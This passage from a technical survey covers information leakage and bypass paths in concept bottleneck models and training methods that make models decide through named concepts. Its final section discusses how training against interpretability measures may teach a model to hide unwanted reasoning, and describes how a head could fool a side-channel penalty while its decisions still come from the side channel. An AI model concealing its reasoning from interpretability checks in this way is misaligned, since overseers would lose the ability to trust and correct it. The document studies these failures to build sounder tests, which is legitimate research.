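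On the robot pictures, this lowered the label-free model's accuracy by 5 to 11 points among the robots with overwritten concepts, depending on the concept set. Overwriting the concepts with true labels lowered it by 5 to 15 points. A standard model trained on accurate concept labels lost no accuracy when it received its own answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the label-free model relied on leaked information, which any correction erases.

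This experiment resembles a same-label swap, but it does not use values from real inputs. For the label-free model, the standard values are the 5th and 95th percentiles of each unit's training values. Setting several units to these extremes at once may produce a combination the head has never received, which could explain part of the loss. Taking each value from another picture with the same label would largely avoid this problem.

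Replacing predicted concepts with their true labels can also lower accuracy on real photographs. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

### Near-zero leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts

A model can also have low leakage scores because its concepts don't affect its decisions. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four types of model on the robots. An energy-based model, which learns how compatible images, concepts and answers are with one another, had by far the lowest leakage, with a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000. A standard bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.0523 and an ICL of 0.0124.

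The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the answer directly from the image, and switches to predicting from the concepts only after someone corrects one. The head was not using the concept units, so nothing pushed them to carry extra information. The standard model's score is misleading in the opposite direction. Its units did contain extra information, but rounding its concept values did not change its accuracy, so there is no sign that its decisions depended on that information.

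The bypass test would identify the energy-based model. If the tester holds the concept values fixed and swaps the image without triggering the switch, the answer changes with the image, and the direct effect equals the total effect. The red-plumage model would pass this test, and only a leakage test can find its fault, so both tests are needed.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts. Both 0.95 and 0.70 become 1, so the head can no longer separate the cardinal from the tanager. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for hard models on all six dataset versions, and Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage on three sets of photographs. How much this hurts performance depends on how much the concept list leaves out.

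| Task accuracy | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard models (three types) | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Standard soft model | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Model with an information-bottleneck penalty | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Ordinary network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

Using hard concepts doesn't reduce accuracy on the bird dataset, because the list of attributes nearly determines the species. On PartImageNet, it removes almost all of the model's accuracy, which confirms that the soft models depended on leakage there.

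Some models described as hard still let a little soft information through. They draw a 0 or 1 at random with the unit's probability, instead of rounding, and average the answers over many draws. Suppose the head gives a 60% chance of "cardinal" when red plumage is present and 0% when it is absent, and the only alternative is "tanager". The averaged chance of "cardinal" is 57% when the unit is at 0.95 and 42% when it is at 0.70, so the model still separates the two species. Park's models average over draws, although the shuffling test suggests little information passed through in practice.

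Independent training keeps the head from learning from leaked information, because the head sees only true labels during training, but the information remains in the units. A linear head trained on 0s and 1s still gives different scores to 0.95 and 0.70, so independent training is safest when combined with rounding. Independent training also lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. In an experiment with only 22 bird concepts, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports 47.6% accuracy for an independently trained model and 73.3% for a model with an added side channel.

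Almudévar and colleagues instead add an information-bottleneck penalty, which discourages a unit from carrying information beyond its label. Formally, it minimises I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that unit j provides about the input once its concept is known. In practice, training adds random noise to each unit and penalises the squared distance between its value and a fixed target, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The penalty pulls the "red" unit towards the same value for every red bird, and the noise blurs the differences that remain.

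The results of Alshami and colleagues suggest that this penalty does not stop the leakage. On PartImageNet, the penalised model reached 72% accuracy, but the true concepts support only about 12%, so its units must have carried other information. On the birds, it had the best task accuracy of all the bottleneck models, but its concept accuracy was only 72%, compared with 95 to 96% for the others.

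Small differences across many units could explain how information gets past the penalty. Suppose two classes have the same 40 concept labels, and every unit is on average 0.25 above its target for one class and 0.25 below it for the other. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single unit then identifies the class only 60% of the time, but the average of all 40 units does so 94% of the time. The leakage scores would also have difficulty detecting these differences, because they examine units singly or in pairs.

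In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) penalise concept-task leakage (CTL) directly. They replace the usual estimate of mutual information with a smooth one that training can reduce step by step. In preliminary tests on news articles with pictures, poorly detected concepts leaked more, and the two types of leakage tended to occur together. They therefore penalise only CTL. They also give the model a more flexible head, which adds up one learned curve per concept. They report a better balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage than competing methods. But because training minimises the leakage score, a low score is weaker evidence that the leakage is gone, so a same-label swap would be a useful independent check.

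### Is leakage always harmful?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models have no real bottleneck, because training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding more. If a unit does encode more, its concept no longer fully explains its value, and a user who overwrites that value may change more than the concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* accepts that units encode more, but denies that this necessarily makes a model less interpretable or harder to correct. It argues that some of this leakage is necessary in practice and that the right kind is benign.

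There is a strong case that a model needs information beyond its listed concepts when accuracy matters and the concept list is incomplete. As the results on PartImageNet show, no head can recover information that the true concepts don't contain. But the concept units don't have to carry the missing information, since a developer could add concepts or use a separate side channel.

The definition of benign leakage in fact requires such a separation. It splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, and sets two conditions:

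- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the remainders hold everything about the answer that the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), so the correctable part holds what the concept itself contributes. The subscript −i means all the other concepts, and Ĉ stands for their representations.

Extra information that stays unchanged when a concept is corrected is effectively a side channel. The red-plumage unit, however, is a single number, so correcting it erases the concept and the extra information together. The defence therefore applies much better to models with vectors or side channels than to the standard model with one number per concept.

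Almudévar and colleagues object that when a unit also encodes other things, nobody can say which value a user should set to mark its concept as "present". The usual workaround is to set the unit to its 5th or 95th percentile. The defence tests corrections in experiments that add a term to the training objective, penalising wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. With this term, a model with 22 concept units and 500 unnamed ones became more accurate as users supplied true concepts, and it outperformed the independently trained model throughout. Leakage therefore does not always prevent useful corrections, although the paper also reports that several leaky models stopped responding to them without the extra term.

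But the experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues showed that a model can benefit from true concepts without relying much on its own. In an even clearer example from the defence, an ordinary network trained with the extra term, but with no concept error and no bottleneck, also learned to respond to corrections. This ability is useful, but because a network without a concept layer can have it too, it is not evidence that a model decides through its concepts.

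The defence argues that critics have no agreed measure by which leaky models are less interpretable. For each species, it compares the five largest weights in the model that has 500 unnamed units with the five largest in the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as between two independently trained models (4.5). Without the extra training term, only 2.0 were the same.

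This comparison shows that the two models rank their most important concepts similarly. It doesn't measure how much of the decision those concepts account for, and hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can outweigh five large ones. The 26-point gap in accuracy between the two models suggests that the unnamed units mattered a great deal. Patching could measure their share directly and so test the claim that leakage makes an explanation less complete.

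The defence also argues that when concepts are missing, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct answer. A model without leakage or a bypass may often be wrong, and its concepts cannot then account for the correct answer, but they still account for every answer it gives. If a model leaks, the listed concepts may not explain even the answers it gives.

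Partial explanations can still be useful, as the paper points out, and a doctor may reasonably prefer an accurate model that explains some of its reasoning to an inaccurate one that explains all of it. The paper accepts the concern that leaked information lets a model rely on misleading correlations, which may fail when conditions change, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks. However, people choose a concept bottleneck model partly so that they can notice and correct such reliance, and they cannot do that if it is hidden inside a unit labelled "red plumage".

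## Can a model be trained to decide through its named concepts?

The tests of the previous sections can become part of training. A patched run uses the same operations as an ordinary run, so a developer can measure how far its output is from the desired output and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Training on concept labels alone is less effective because it rewards a unit for matching its label whether or not the output depends on that unit.

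### Training on swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. It needs what the swap test needs, a simple causal model and an alignment between its variables and parts of the network. For each base b and source s, it makes the same swap in both and penalises the difference:

loss = Σ L(network's output after the swap, simple model's answer after the swap)

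The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and L is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy. If the loss is zero for every pair, the simple model correctly predicts the result of every swap of the chosen variable.

A small network that computes p AND q illustrates the effect. Its inputs are 0 or 1, its hidden units are h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1. It is right on all four inputs, but six of the 32 possible swaps fail. For example, if both inputs are 1 and h₁ comes from a run with p = 1 and q = 0, the answer should stay "true", but the sum is 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not above the threshold. One training step on a failed swap raised the two large weights by about 0.05 and lowered the threshold to about 0.95, and every swap then succeeded. The two small weights stayed at 0.05, so each unit still leaks information about the other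 input, but this no longer changes any answer.

In a larger experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three the network should report. At each position, the training images left out certain digits that appeared there in the test images. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of an image network into quarters, one for each digit, and swapped the quarters between images.

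| Training | Correct answers, training images | Correct answers, test images | Correct swaps, training images | Correct swaps, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus digit labels | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Extra images with digits pasted in | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps, including between positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
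| Swaps within one position only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

The second row most closely matches how a concept bottleneck model is trained, since it combines the task error with an error for each labelled digit. The labels made almost no difference to the swap results. The last two rows show that much of the success on test images came from moving digits between positions, which let the network practise combinations missing from its training images.

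Pasting digits into new images worked nearly as well here as swapping internal values. On a language task where the model judges how two sentences are related, adding training sentences worked less well than swapping, producing perfect answers but very low swap accuracy. Swap training brought both accuracies close to 100%, as long as the researchers aligned the variable with the middle layers or later ones.

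None of these experiments used a concept bottleneck model, but the method applies directly. If a swap replaces all the concept units at once, the loss also penalises a side channel. In the invented cardinal model, whose logit is 2r + 2t + 3z − 3.5, giving the gull's photograph the cardinal's concept units produces a logit of 0.5. The answer is therefore "cardinal", as the simple model predicts, but the cross-entropy is 0.47, compared with 0.03 for the cardinal's own photograph. Training would therefore keep increasing the weights on the red feathers and the tuft.

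The main difficulty is specifying the simple model. Digit tasks come with a rule, but the bird photographs have no rule that covers every combination of attributes.

### Another model's answers as the target

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) use an existing model's answers instead of writing a rule. They use CEBaB, the restaurant reviews that crowdworkers edited one aspect at a time. Their proxy model P starts as a copy of a trained sentiment classifier N and reserves part of its internal state for each aspect.

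Suppose a review x praises the food, and the edited version x̃ criticises it. The proxy reads x, but the part of its state reserved for food comes from a third review, s, which also criticises the food. Its output should match what N predicts for x̃. Training combines two losses:

- mimic loss = CE(N(x), P(x))
- swap loss = CE(N(x̃), P(x with the food part from s))

CE is cross-entropy. If P matched N perfectly in both cases, swapping the food part would have the same effect as editing the whole review. For the reviews in question, this would rule out a bypass, because no other route could carry information about the edit that affects the output. It would also rule out harmful leakage, because s can be any review with the right food label, so no other information in the food part could affect the output.

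The trained proxies fell short of that, but they improved on earlier methods. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the scores for the five star ratings. For a classifier based on GPT-2, the error was 0.60 for the best earlier method and 0.41 for the proxy. When the proxy predicted changes in its own output instead of the original classifier's, the error was 0.36. The proxy was also slightly better at the rating task, with an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.65.

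The comparison included a small concept bottleneck that predicted the four aspects and used a simple formula to estimate the classifier's output from them. Its error was 0.60, and adding the edited reviews to its training data did not reduce it. Its concept values (positive, negative or unknown) may be too coarse to reproduce the classifier's output, whereas each reserved part of the GPT-2 proxy holds 192 numbers.

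The training used 19,684 pairs based on human edits, and few datasets include such edits. When real reviews with the desired labels replaced the edits, the proxy's error in predicting its own changes rose from 0.36 to 0.41. The proxy also keeps all of the original network's connections, so it would fail a check of its graph, and only experiments can show how much information bypasses the reserved parts.

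### Penalising the side channel

Debot and Marra train against bypassing without a rule or edited inputs. Their loss is

task error + α × concept error + β × D

where D is the gap between the model's normal prediction and its prediction when a fixed, learned value replaces the side channel's content. The developer sets α and β. For a yes-or-no answer, one measure of the gap is the difference between the two probabilities.

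The penalty can respond to dependence that a count of changed decisions misses, because it uses probabilities. In an earlier example, a side-channel unit z repeated the concept c, and the model answered "yes" when 2c + 1.5z − 1 was above zero. Replacing z with 0.5 changed no decisions. But if that sum is a logit, the replacement lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.92 to 0.85 when c is 1, and raises it from 0.27 to 0.44 when c is 0. The penalty would therefore push the weight on z towards zero.

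The penalty lowered the accuracy of the model with a linear head by only about 0.2 points on CelebA. However, choosing the most accurate penalised version tends to select a weak penalty, and stronger ones can reduce accuracy more. With the penalty, most of the head's total weight for "young" moved from the side channel to the concepts, and attributes such as "gray hair" now had the largest weights. Penalised models also responded better to corrected concepts.

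Two older approaches helped less. One switches off the whole side channel for randomly chosen batches of training data, much as Steerling-8B's training switched off parts of its residual. The other splits the score into a part from the concepts and a part from the side channel, and trains the concept part to predict the answer by itself. This method made the model only slightly less dependent on the side channel.

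Penalizing the side channel may push information into the concept units as leakage if those units are soft and the task error can adjust them. Neither condition held in Debot and Marra's experiments, but a developer who trains differently should measure leakage before and after adding the penalty.

### Rewarding effects through the right concepts

CCW-Net has no side channel, so its extra losses address how the head uses the concept units. Rountree and colleagues define these losses using changes in the head's output. Let h₀ be the output when all units are zero, Δ the change when all units go from zero to their actual values, and Δⱼ the change when only unit j does. Let Δ̃ⱼ be the change when unit j takes a value typical of the opposite label and the other units stay as they are. Y is the correct output and n is the number of concepts present.

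| Term | Requirement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Switching on an absent concept changes nothing | Σ ‖Δ̃ⱼ‖² over absent concepts |
| Sufficiency | The present concepts' separate effects add up to the correct output | ‖h₀ + Σ Δⱼ − Y‖², summing Δⱼ over present concepts |
| Independence | The separate effects add up to the joint effect | ‖Δ − Σ Δⱼ‖², summing Δⱼ over all concepts |
| Presence | Each present concept has at least an equal share of the effect | Σ max(0, ‖Δ‖/n − ‖Δⱼ‖)² over present concepts |

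The values for the opposite label come from a generative model that Rountree and colleagues fit to the concept units and refit during training.

The necessity term conflicts with the ordinary meaning of a concept. It requires the pitch command to stay the same when "dive" is switched on during a climb, or "climb" during a dive. With yes-or-no units, both edits produce the same concept layer, with both units on, so one output would have to match two different commands. Vectors can avoid this contradiction, because a "dive" vector generated for a climbing aircraft can differ from one generated in a real dive.

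The results fit this explanation. With 16 numbers per concept, the four terms raised the active share (the share of the measured effect that comes from present concepts) by 8.1 points on the aircraft task and 11.8 on the driving task. With one number per concept, the changes were −0.9 and 2.4 points. The terms may work best when units can hold information beyond their labels. The terms also affect corrections, since a user who switches on "climb" should switch off "dive" at the same time.

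| Model and task | Active share without the four terms | Active share with them |
|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net, aircraft | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| CCW-Net, driving | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| CCW-Net, aircraft, 10% wrong labels | 59.6% | 70.4% |
| CCW-Net, aircraft, placebo concept added | 0.9% | 67.0% |
| CW-Net, aircraft | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| CW-Net, driving | 33.1% | 37.2% |

The gain on the driving task is within the variation between training runs. The placebo experiment described earlier gives the strongest evidence that the terms have an effect.

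The loss terms left task error about the same in CCW-Net. In CW-Net, they raised it from 0.122 to 0.233 on the aircraft task and from 0.0015 to 0.0276 on the driving task, but barely changed the active share. The loss terms could not make up for CW-Net's architecture, which spreads effects across all the concepts.

Not all four terms were needed. On the driving task with vector units, the necessity term alone gave 77.2%, compared with 75.3% for all four terms and 63.5% for none. On the aircraft task, in a version with a larger concept predictor, leaving out the presence term gave 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for all four.

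Wrong labels do more damage than missing ones. In that larger version, the active share fell to 93.3% when only 10% of the data was labelled, and to 71.6% when 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels determine which concepts should have an effect under the losses, so a wrong label rewards the wrong effect. Labels also shape the units directly, which explains why wrong labels did harm even without the extra terms.

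### Building the bottleneck from existing features

Another approach is to choose concepts that the network already represents, so that it has less reason to go around them. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, call their version M-CBM. It has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a finished image network. This is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once.
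2. Show a multimodal language model, GPT-4.1, images that do and do not activate each feature, and ask it to name the feature.
3. Have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for each name.
4. Train concept units on these labels, and then a linear head with few nonzero weights.

To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to make up 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class score. If the contributions have sizes 6, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, it takes four concepts. The table compares the models' accuracy when this count averages five.

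| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Best other bottleneck model tested | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The concept units predicted their labels fairly well. On the bird photographs, a unit gave a higher value to a random image with the concept than to one without it about 90% of the time. But GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels for this test, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which may not always match what is in the photographs.

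M-CBM has no path around its concept units, and its concepts reduce accuracy less than lists written in advance, which weakens the case for adding a side channel. The remaining accuracy gap of three to seven points still gives developers a reason to add one. The head can also gain from leakage. When De Santis and colleagues used random words as concepts for bird images, accuracy was lower than with real concepts at five contributing concepts but similar at ten or more.

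Labels can make this problem much worse. An earlier method labelled a concept only in images of the classes assigned to it. When its concepts were random words, the model still matched the original network's accuracy using one or two concepts per prediction, because learning such a concept is almost the same as learning the class. The standard bird dataset gives every image of a species the same concept labels, which allows a similar shortcut.

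M-CBM's concepts come from features of the original network, but its concept units don't have to use those features. De Santis and colleagues train the units on GPT-4.1's labels because a name is only a guess at what a feature responds to, so a unit could match its labels using other features. A tester could check for this by ablating the original feature and seeing whether the unit's value falls. A second test could compare how the original network's answer changes when the feature is ablated with how M-CBM's answer changes when the concept is removed. De Santis and colleagues did not use circuit analysis but suggest it as future work.

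### Does training on a test spoil it?

Many people who work on AI safety object to training on interpretability measures, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) calls *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." They worry that penalising whatever a detector finds may teach a model to hide unwanted reasoning instead of abandoning it. A forum post about Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies the objection to concept labels, warning that matching activations to labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions.

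The side-channel penalty allows a similar failure. Suppose the concepts determine the answer, and the side channel z also contains it. The head could learn to use the concepts when z equals the fixed replacement value, and to use z otherwise. Its predictions with and without the side channel would always agree, so the penalty would be zero. But every ordinary decision would come from z, and correcting a concept would not change it. Debot and Marra's penalised models responded better to corrections, which suggests that they did not learn to do this, but the penalty alone does not rule it out.

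The objection is weaker against swap training than against concept labels, because the swap loss measures a unit's effect on the output. A network that passes every possible swap actually decides through its named concepts. In practice, training covers only some swaps, and a model can still fail on the others.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda says he does not know whether using these methods to train the most advanced models would be good on balance, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. A commenter replies that interpretability tools are needed as "our held-out test set for alignment". The two positions are compatible for a concept bottleneck model if the developer trains on some tests and keeps others for evaluation.

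One safeguard is to evaluate the model with an estimator separate from the training losses. Rountree and colleagues calculate the active share by swapping values between real test inputs, without the generative model or the all-zero reference that the losses use. Swapping real values would also expose the head that detects the replacement value, because z from another photograph would change its output. Their estimator still measured a sizeable placebo effect after training with the four terms, so it can detect faults that the losses failed to remove. But both the estimator and the losses favour a small effect from absent concepts, so a model that pitched down whenever "climb" was present could score well on both.

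Held-out interventions test whether the network has learned more than the particular swaps used in training. In the digit experiment, the network trained on swaps within one position failed most swaps on test images. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing explanations on data where the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. For birds, this could mean training on swaps between ordinary photographs and testing on edited ones, such as the blue jay with a yellow crown. Holding out a whole kind of swap is a harder test than holding out random pairs. Either test becomes less independent if the developer keeps retraining until the held-out score improves, because that score then guides the training too.

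A new search for bypass paths is most conclusive when the graph has none, because training changes a network's weights but not its wiring. If a side channel remains, the tester should repeat the search on the trained model and look for the pair of inputs with the largest direct effect, because training may have closed the bypass edges that its loss measured and strengthened others.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which measures how much a model can compute without readable intermediate steps, recommends a similar stress test, in which the tester looks for questions about the model's reasoning that can't be answered by reading a supposedly readable node. The paper also suggests considering what training rewarded the node for. By that standard, a unit trained only on concept labels is more trustworthy than one also trained to reduce task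 error.

A search that finds no bypass path is only weak evidence that none exists, unless the model's architecture rules one out. The search also cannot detect leakage, so the tester has to repeat the same-label swaps after training.
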